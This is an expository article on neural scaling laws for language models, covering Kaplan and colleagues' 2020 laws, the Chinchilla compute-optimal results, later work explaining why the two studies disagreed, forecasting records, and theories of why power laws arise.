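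Kaplan et al. compared their rule with the usual practice of training a model until it has almost converged, which they took to mean stopping at 2% above the converged loss. To reach the same loss, a run that followed their rule would use a model 2.7 times larger, make 7.7 times fewer updates and need 65% less compute.

Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A smaller model takes less compute to run after training, while a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45% fewer updates, which can save time if enough hardware is available.

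Under this rule, the amount of text per parameter falls quickly as budgets grow. The fitted formulas in the paper's appendix give optimal values of 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens at a C_min of 1 PF-day, or about 15 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 PF-days they give about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, or 0.6 tokens per parameter. OpenAI followed the general approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The GPT-3 paper, as quoted by the blogger nostalgebraist in *the scaling inconsistency*, cites the 2020 analysis for its choice of "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Later work recommended more tokens per parameter.

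### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold at very large scale. To avoid overfitting, dataset size D must grow as N^0.74, where N is model size. The best N grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so D must grow as C^0.54. But the amount of text processed in compute-efficient training grows only as about C^0.26. Eventually a model would overfit even without repeating any text.

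The conflict also shows up in the losses. By the data law, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) if text grows that slowly, while the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). At some point the compute law gives a lower loss than any model could achieve with the text it has read. Kaplan and colleagues put that point at roughly:

- 10,000 PF-days of compute
- 1 trillion parameters
- 1 trillion tokens
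- a loss of 1.7 nats per token

They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The figures are sensitive to the constants in the formula for text use, which the paper gives in two versions. The appendix version gives 20 billion tokens at 1 PF-day and has an exponent of 0.27, which puts the crossing at about 11,000 PF-days. The main text version gives 40 billion tokens at 1 PF-day and has an exponent of 0.26, which moves the crossing to roughly 100,000 PF-days.

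Kaplan et al. concluded that at least one law must fail at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that a transformer at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Later estimates of the floor, 1.69 and 1.82 nats, are close to that figure, although they come from different text. The crossing alone is weak evidence for the conjecture, because any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere.

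A follow-up paper from OpenAI offered a less dramatic explanation, which *the scaling inconsistency* covers at length. Larger models learn more from each token the first time they read it, which is why increasing N helps more than increasing the number of updates. But each token contains a limited amount to learn. Once a model learns nearly all of it in a single pass, making the model larger cannot speed up learning much further, and the rule of stopping 10% above the converged loss no longer works because one pass already takes the model closer than that. From then on, the data law determines how quickly the loss falls, and extra compute should go mainly towards more text. On this account, the crossing marks a change in what limits the model, and the entropy of language could be well below 1.7 nats.

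### The caveats in the 2020 paper

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws, and they found the dependence on model size and compute especially mysterious. They wrote that without a theory, it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They had little confidence in the formula for B_crit far outside the range of losses they had measured, and a different B_crit would change the balance between larger batches and more updates. Their estimate of compute also left out part of attention, which could distort the compute laws when the number of tokens in a sequence exceeds about 12 times the network's width.

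Kaplan et al. had tuned the learning rate but thought they might have missed another important setting, such as the size of a network's random starting weights. The best learning rate also depends on how long a run will last. A short run may work with a higher rate than one that continues almost to convergence, but they had not tested this. This matters for the allocation because they compared runs of very different lengths to reach their advice, which was to train large models briefly.

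## How later work corrected and tested the language-model laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested how to divide compute between model size and training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and that the largest models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

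Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, because large updates speed up early training and small ones let the model settle at the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every run and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through it. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million.

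### Three estimates of the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponents a and b in three ways. For a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^a and the best amount of text as C^b.

The training-curve envelope method uses complete learning curves. The researchers trained each model size four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths varied by a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded the model size and tokens processed for the run with the lowest loss. Power laws fitted to those points gave exponents of a = 0.50 for model size and b = 0.50 for tokens. Every lowest-loss point fell in the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling.

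For its IsoFLOP profiles, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget it trained models of many sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allowed. Very small models cannot make full use of that much text, and very large ones get too little of it, so a graph of loss against model size forms a valley. The paper fitted a parabola to each valley to find the model size with the lowest loss. Across the budgets, the best model size grew with compute to the power a = 0.49, and the number of training tokens to the power b = 0.51. Repeating the analysis on a different web collection and on computer code also showed that model size and training tokens should grow at roughly equal rates.

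The parametric fit puts all the final losses into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text for a limited number of updates. This additive law is the main alternative to Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The fit gave a = 0.46 and b = 0.54.

### How the formula divides a budget

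The exponents a and b follow from α and β. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C / 6N, so the loss becomes

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As in Kaplan and colleagues' derivation, the loss is lowest where a slight increase in N lowers one term by as much as it raises the other:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Replacing D with C / 6N and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C / 6)^a and D_opt = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^b

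where a = β / (α + β), b = α / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α + β)).

If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. If β is smaller than α, the loss due to limited text shrinks more slowly than the loss due to limited model size, so the larger share of extra compute should go to text. The estimate a = 0.46 corresponds to a β about 15% smaller than α.

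### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

The envelope method implies that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 1 trillion on 21.2 trillion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C / 120.

The two papers' advice diverges quickly as budgets grow. With 100 times more compute, it becomes:

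| Source of the exponents | Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (a = 0.73) | 29 times | 3.5 times | falls to about an eighth |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, envelope (a = 0.50) | 10 times | 10 times | unchanged |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP (a = 0.49) | 9.5 times | 10.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, parametric (a = 0.46) | 8.3 times | 12 times | 1.4 times |

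Suppose a developer starts with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, then increases compute 100-fold. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents would give about 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens, while equal scaling would give 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, more than 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing the loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now often train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

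### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the estimated best size was about 67 billion parameters by the envelope method and about 40 billion by the parametric fit. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a size near the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

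Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, a difference in loss of about 0.08 nats. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Because Chinchilla was trained on far more text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on other tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench.

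The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), which by itself lowers the loss, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. The results are good evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many for the budget, but they do not show whether 70 billion was the best choice, because only those two sizes were compared at this scale and nobody trained a 40-billion or 100-billion model. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size grow more slowly at their highest budgets, and thought they might still be overestimating the best size for very large budgets.

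### Why the two studies disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla law but, like Kaplan and colleagues, left out the embedding parameters and looked only at small models. They got an exponent for model size close to 0.73, even though the Chinchilla law splits extra compute about equally between model size and training data.

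A simplified case shows how this can happen. Here N counts the parameters outside the embedding table. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, N grows as the cube of the width, while the table grows in proportion to the width, and so as N^(1/3). In a very small network the table makes up nearly the whole model, so the total size also grows roughly as N^(1/3). If the loss follows the Chinchilla formula for the total size, with α = β, but compute is counted as 6ND, the loss is lowest when D grows as N^(1/3). Compute then grows as N × N^(1/3), or N^(4/3), so N grows as C^0.75. In a very large network the table is a negligible share of the parameters, and the exponent returns to 0.5.

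Porian, Wortsman and colleagues approached the question by experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then changed the training setup one step at a time. In all they made more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes between 5 million and 901 million parameters. These are their results on a large collection of web text:

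| Setup | Exponent a for model size | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave 0.88. They got 0.73 only after correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 with a similar correction.

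The output layer turns a network's final numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Kaplan and colleagues' models, it shared its parameters with the embedding table, which is probably why they left out its compute as well. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer multiplies by all its parameters. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving out the output layer undercounted compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

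Warmup is the period at the start of a training run when the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, in every run. This was at least as much text as a small model should have been trained on in its whole run. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warmup, which made the best model size look too small at low compute budgets and seem to grow too fast as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

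With about 524,000 tokens in each batch, the best small models received only a few hundred updates. In the last step, Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and a third optimizer setting separately for each model size, which brought the exponent to 0.50.

Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference to the exponent. Matching the decay schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup agreed with Chinchilla without any decay. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that a matching schedule lowers the loss, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

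These experiments used budgets of only up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, far below Chinchilla's, so they explain the disagreement better than they confirm the rule for large models. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, add that each fit used only 16 runs, with losses interpolated between saved stages of training. Still, two independent explanations both trace the disagreement to the small models. A study that tunes its small models badly, or undercounts their size, will probably recommend that N grow too fast.

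Chinchilla's own results seem less fragile. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, repeated the analysis with different counts of the models' parameters and found no meaningful change in the law or in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. When they deliberately added errors to the counts, the results withstood sizable errors, but additive or systematic errors could make the best ratio change with the compute budget. Leaving an embedding table out of the count has a similar effect, because the table makes up a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

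### Errors in the fitting

For Gopher's compute budget, the parametric fit recommended 40 billion parameters, which works out to about 60 tokens per parameter, three times the usual ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the low estimate of model size to curvature in their data and to a fitting method that gave less weight to the runs that used the least compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a simpler cause. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so they reconstructed it from the published plots. The *Practical Scaling Laws* paper counts 245 points in this reconstruction, for models between 57 million and 16 billion parameters. The published formula did not fit these points. The optimizer used to find its constants had stopped too early because the error it was minimizing was poorly scaled. Rounding the constants for print made the fit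 worse. A small change in an exponent has a large effect when D is large. At 1 trillion tokens, rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 would raise the data term by about 15%.

The stated uncertainty was also implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a in the parametric fit, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 in the IsoFLOP analysis. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals as narrow as the parametric fit's would require more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. Their corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, which strengthens the case for equal scaling. Predictions made with the constants printed in the 2022 paper are therefore biased.

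Outsiders can seldom check a fit this closely. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 19 came with analysis code, 23 did not describe how the fit was optimized, and 15 did not explain how parameters or FLOPs were counted. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 for each law, and only 13 papers included any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

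Fitting a parabola to an IsoFLOP curve assumes that the curve is symmetrical around its lowest point. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues that reports systematic biases in these fits. One possible source is asymmetry. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss curve at a fixed compute budget is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis for N only if α = β. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the parabola tends to put the lowest point slightly off. If the tested sizes are spread around the true optimum in the same way at every budget, this error multiplies every estimate of N_opt by the same factor and doesn't change the estimated exponent. If the spread differs between budgets, the exponent can change too.

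### The record of forecasts

Chinchilla tested a recommendation about model size. A stricter test is to predict a large model's loss in advance and compare the prediction with the result. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes such a test. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to predict the model's final loss on the company's internal code, and the prediction was very close.

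Few developers have published comparable tests since, and Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share data on pretraining loss. One recent test comes from Delphi, a project cited in *Ambiguous Fits*, which reports scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times beyond the fitted range. Published forecasts are probably more accurate than the full set, because companies have little reason to announce failures.

Researchers can run a weaker version of the test on old data by hiding the most expensive runs and predicting them from the rest. The *Skaling* paper did this with several public collections of runs. On one of them, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside the range. The paper's own formula, which couples N and D, had about the same error there as the Chinchilla formula. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the same collection, the Chinchilla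 formula's error far outside the range rose fourfold, to more than six times that of the coupled formula. So the choice of formula can matter much more when the runs cover the range of N and D poorly. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far one can safely extrapolate.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Researchers can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know how well it will do on a particular task. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and being able to multiply, for example, helps predict very few of them. Two models can have the same average loss and differ greatly on those few tokens.

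Scores also respond unevenly to better predictions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If the probability of getting each step right rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the loss per step falls from 0.22 to 0.11 nats, while the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 11% to 35%. In a multiple-choice test, the model answers correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. If the right option gets 0.4, the model is correct when three wrong options get 0.2 each and incorrect when one of them gets 0.5, even though the loss on the right option is the same in both cases.

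People have found benchmark scores hard to forecast without a fitted law. Before Chinchilla, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU. Their average prediction was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Chinchilla exceeded both figures in March 2022.

Developers have had some success using fitted laws to predict performance on tasks. Before training its largest Llama 3 model (2024), Meta predicted how much probability the model would assign to the correct answers on a science exam, then converted that into accuracy using a curve fitted to earlier models. The forecast extended over about four orders of magnitude of compute and was slightly too low.

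Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate step. They found that with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks follows a power law in compute. For example, if multiplying compute by some fixed factor halves this quantity, repeating the increase takes a model from 25% accuracy to 50%, then to 71% and 84%. Their direct method extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors in the first step carry over into the second.

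In pooled data from earlier work on task performance, however, scaling was predictable only 39% of the time, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. This is compatible with Krajewski and colleagues' result, since they held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. A developer who keeps the training recipe the same and picks a task on which small models already score above chance can reasonably hope to forecast the score. One curve is much less likely to work for many tasks, training sets and kinds of model.

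### What the loss captures and misses today

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses and suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in December with Anthropic's figures and described the measure's weaknesses.

The table shows how far loss and ability can diverge. Its losses and scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

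| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. From the same OpenAI data, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

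In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much models that anyone can download improve at a fixed loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their capability scores from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. The prediction accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Loss was informative about capability, but about half of the models' improvement over time did not show up in it. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. The result was much the same whether loss was measured on web text, code or other material. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading closed models.

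The relation between loss and capability may also be changing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's account of the same analysis. Some of the jump could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used a small test set and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

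Developers can also easily make loss worse on purpose, which matters if a limit is based on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Less obvious methods include changing the tokenizer or training on something other than next-token prediction. Kaplan mentions one such alternative, text diffusion, which applies the idea behind image diffusion models to words. Customers buy the finished model, so a worse loss after pretraining would do a developer little harm.

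Loss can still be a useful guide to pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating that a measure of next-token prediction still tracks so well how capable models seem in practice. He would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. Without compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods.

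Better methods seem to have mattered a great deal at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, many of them far less, and Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to a model's ability than training compute. A scaling law relates loss to compute for one combination of data, architecture and training method. Improving any of these can shift the whole curve, and developers then need new small runs to fit it again.

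## Why the laws are expected to be predictable

Developers need some idea of why a scaling law exists to judge how far it holds beyond the fitted range, since a good fit alone does not show this. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2020. A complete theory would explain why the loss falls smoothly instead of in jumps, why the curve is a power law and not an exponential, and why the exponent has the value it does. The existing theories mostly explain the smoothness and shape well, but the exponent is much harder to explain.

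### Fitting a function in small pieces

One explanation treats training as a kind of curve fitting. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start with an unknown function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and approximate it by cutting the space of inputs into cubes with sides of length s. That takes N = s^(−d) cubes. If the model gives each cube one constant value, its error is proportional to s and its squared error to s². If it fits a sloping plane in each cube, the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is then

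L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Halving s divides the loss by 16 but multiplies the number of cubes by 2^d, which is 4 when d = 2, 256 when d = 8, and about 9 × 10¹⁵ when d = 53.

The step from cubes to neural networks is a conjecture. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined together, and Sharma and Kaplan assume that N parameters can adjust about N pieces independently. They also assume that d is much smaller than the number of pixels or words in the input. A photograph may have a million pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they occupy a curved surface, called a manifold, whose dimension d is much lower than that of the space of all possible pixel values. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent as squared error because a small error in a prediction raises the cross-entropy above its minimum by an amount proportional to the square of the error.

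In this theory, the loss falls smoothly because the pieces shrink gradually, and it follows a power law because of the geometry. The theory also suggests why the laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. If d is large, even a small improvement in resolution requires an enormous increase in N, so a modest range of resolutions covers many orders of magnitude of model size.

To test the exponent, Sharma and Kaplan created random "teacher" networks that responded to between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teachers on unlimited fresh examples, and estimated d separately from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The measured exponents were almost exactly 4/d. When they penalized the error raised to a power p instead of its square, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as the derivation requires. They also added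 together two teachers with three inputs each. The combined task had six dimensions, but a student could learn the two halves separately, and the exponent was that of a three-dimensional task.

The evidence from real data is weaker. A small image classifier fitted the rule quite well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, but the power laws were less clear on three other image collections. For language, the exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. A d of 90 would give an exponent of 0.044, little more than half the real one. They had expected 4/d to be only a lower limit on the exponent, since a network can exploit any simple structure in the function, so the mismatch does not refute the theory. But the measured d would not have given an accurate forecast of the language exponent. The method for estimating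 d is also unreliable above about 20.

### When chance sets the error

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from parameters to data. With D training examples spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the model is right at the training examples and smooth between them, its loss falls as a power of that distance. For a model made of flat pieces, the exponent in D is again about 4/d. The paper calls this resolution-limited scaling.

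A different exponent applies when a small model has far more data than it needs. Its loss is close to the best it can reach, and most of the remaining excess arises because the parameters depend slightly on which examples were sampled. By the sampling argument that Kaplan and colleagues used for their overfitting penalty, this excess falls as 1/D, whatever the data. Similarly, when a very wide network trains on a few examples, the excess falls as 1/width. Bahri and colleagues call both cases variance-limited.

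| What grows | Condition | Exponent of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model is effectively unlimited | About 4/d |
| Parameters | The data are effectively unlimited | About 4/d |
| Data | The model is small and D is far larger than N | 1 |
| Width | The dataset is small and the width is far larger than D | 1 |

Bahri and colleagues tested the predicted exponent of 1 by training networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. They found exponents close to 1 for several architectures, datasets and loss functions. In the resolution-limited case, the exponent followed 4/d for teacher and student networks, but its relation to dimension was less clear for standard image collections. Practical training is closer to the resolution-limited case, where the evidence is weaker.

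Their experiments on what changes an exponent are more informative. When they merged the 100 picture categories in CIFAR-100 into broader groups, the classifier's performance changed but the exponent for data did not. Adding random noise to the pictures in CIFAR-10 changed the exponent a great deal. The exponent seems to depend mainly on the inputs, and much less on the task.

For simpler models, which combine a fixed set of features linearly, Bahri and colleagues derived the exponent from the spectrum of the data. The spectrum lists how much the data vary along each independent direction, starting with the largest. Suppose the variance along direction i falls as 1/i^(1+α). A model that has learned the first n directions misses the rest, whose total variance falls as n^(−α). The power law in the loss then comes directly from a power law in the data. But large networks learn their own features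 during training, so the spectrum of any fixed set is only a rough guide to how they will scale.

### Many skills of unequal frequency

The same sum appears in theories that treat learning as collecting separate items. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) reduced learning to memorization. Each example has one feature out of infinitely many, and the model answers correctly only if it has seen that feature before. If feature i has probability θ_i, the chance of an error after n examples is

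Σ θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

This is the chance that the next example has feature i, multiplied by the chance that none of the previous n had it, and summed over all features. The shape of the learning curve depends on the probabilities:

- If there are m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m).
- If the probabilities fall as a power law, i^(−(1+α)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).
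- If the probabilities fall exponentially with i, the error falls as 1/n.

Power laws are common in this model, but exponents below 1 require a long tail of rare features. Hutter adds that a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data normally has an exponent of 1/2 or 1. The much smaller exponents in real experiments therefore suggest that the data always contain something more to learn. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same formula.

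Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to language models. They assume that a network learns indivisible skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. To see how this produces a scaling law, suppose each prediction requires exactly one skill, and the k-th most common skill is required with probability proportional to 1/k^1.5. The loss on a prediction is 1 nat if the model has the skill and 3 nats if it does not.

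| Skills learned, n | Predictions that need a missing skill | Loss | Loss above the floor of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.2% | 1.303 | 0.303 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.153 | 0.153 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 1.077 | 0.077 |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 1.038 | 0.038 |

Learning four times as many skills halves the loss above the floor, so the exponent is 0.5. In general, if the frequency of the k-th skill falls as k^(−(1+α)), the frequencies of all skills beyond the n-th add up to roughly a constant times n^(−α).

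Michaud and colleagues then relate the number of skills learned, n, to parameters and data. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, they assume the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. The n-th skill has frequency p_n and appears about D × p_n times in D examples, so the rarest skill the network can learn has p_n proportional to 1/D. So n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data is α/(1+α). In the example above, halving the loss above the floor takes 4 times the parameters or 8 times the data.

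They built an artificial task to check that real networks can behave this way. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and supplied 100 bits, and the network had to work out whether three bits specific to that subtask contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. As they enlarged the networks or the training set, performance on each subtask improved abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. Averaged over all subtasks, these abrupt improvements produced a loss that fell as a smooth power law.

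Real language models fit this theory only loosely. Michaud and colleagues followed about 10 million tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which would mean that a typical prediction draws on many skills. The losses also did not split into learned and unlearned groups, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. When the researchers automatically sorted the models' predictions into apparent skills, the frequencies of those skills roughly followed the power law that the theory needs, though the researchers call this finding tentative.

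The theory does poorly on a harder test, the relation between the two exponents. It predicts that the data exponent, α/(1+α), is always smaller than the parameter exponent, α. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla results, they got 0.347 for parameters, which implies 0.258 for data, but they got 0.367. The theory's assumption that every skill takes the same number of parameters could easily be wrong, and changing it would change the relation.

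Skills can also depend on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an artificial language in which nested rules generate every example. Its learning curve is S-shaped, with error falling slowly at first and then rapidly. Structure in the data alone does not produce a power law, and the frequencies of the features also matter.

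### The statistics of language

Long before neural networks were trained on text, linguists knew of power laws in it, such as Zipf's law, which holds that the k-th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives neural scaling from Zipf's law in several steps.

Because of the long tail of rare words, new words keep appearing in a text, but more and more slowly. The number of different words among the first t grows as t^β, with β less than 1, which is Heaps' law. Hilberg's hypothesis is the corresponding claim about information, that the entropy of a passage of t tokens has one part proportional to t, which is the unpredictability that never goes away, and a second part that grows only as t^β. Differentiating the second part shows that one more token adds an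 amount proportional to t^(−(1−β)) to it. This amount is the extra uncertainty about the next token for a reader who has seen only t tokens, compared with one who has seen unlimited text. Its decline as t grows is a scaling law for data with an exponent of 1 − β.

Dębowski illustrates the link between words and information with an artificial text in which each statement gives the number of a fact and whether that fact is true. Whether it is true is unpredictable the first time the fact comes up and certain after that. If the numbers follow Zipf's law, the text also obeys Heaps' law and Hilberg's hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues' skills have much the same role as these facts.

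For real text, estimates from a compression program give a β of about 0.8 in many languages. That implies exponents of 0.2 for data and, by the skills formula, 0.25 for parameters, much larger than Kaplan and colleagues' values. This gap is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because Dębowski's general theorem proves only that the loss cannot fall faster than a certain rate, which allows smaller exponents, and because the 2020 fits did not include a floor on the loss, which makes exponents look smaller. But a theory that only limits the exponent is of little use for forecasting. Dębowski also notes that nobody seems to have derived the law for compute in this way.

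Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do calculate an exponent. Their argument is that more data lets a model use words from further back. It relies on two properties of the text:

- The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). This β is unrelated to the one in Heaps' law.
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

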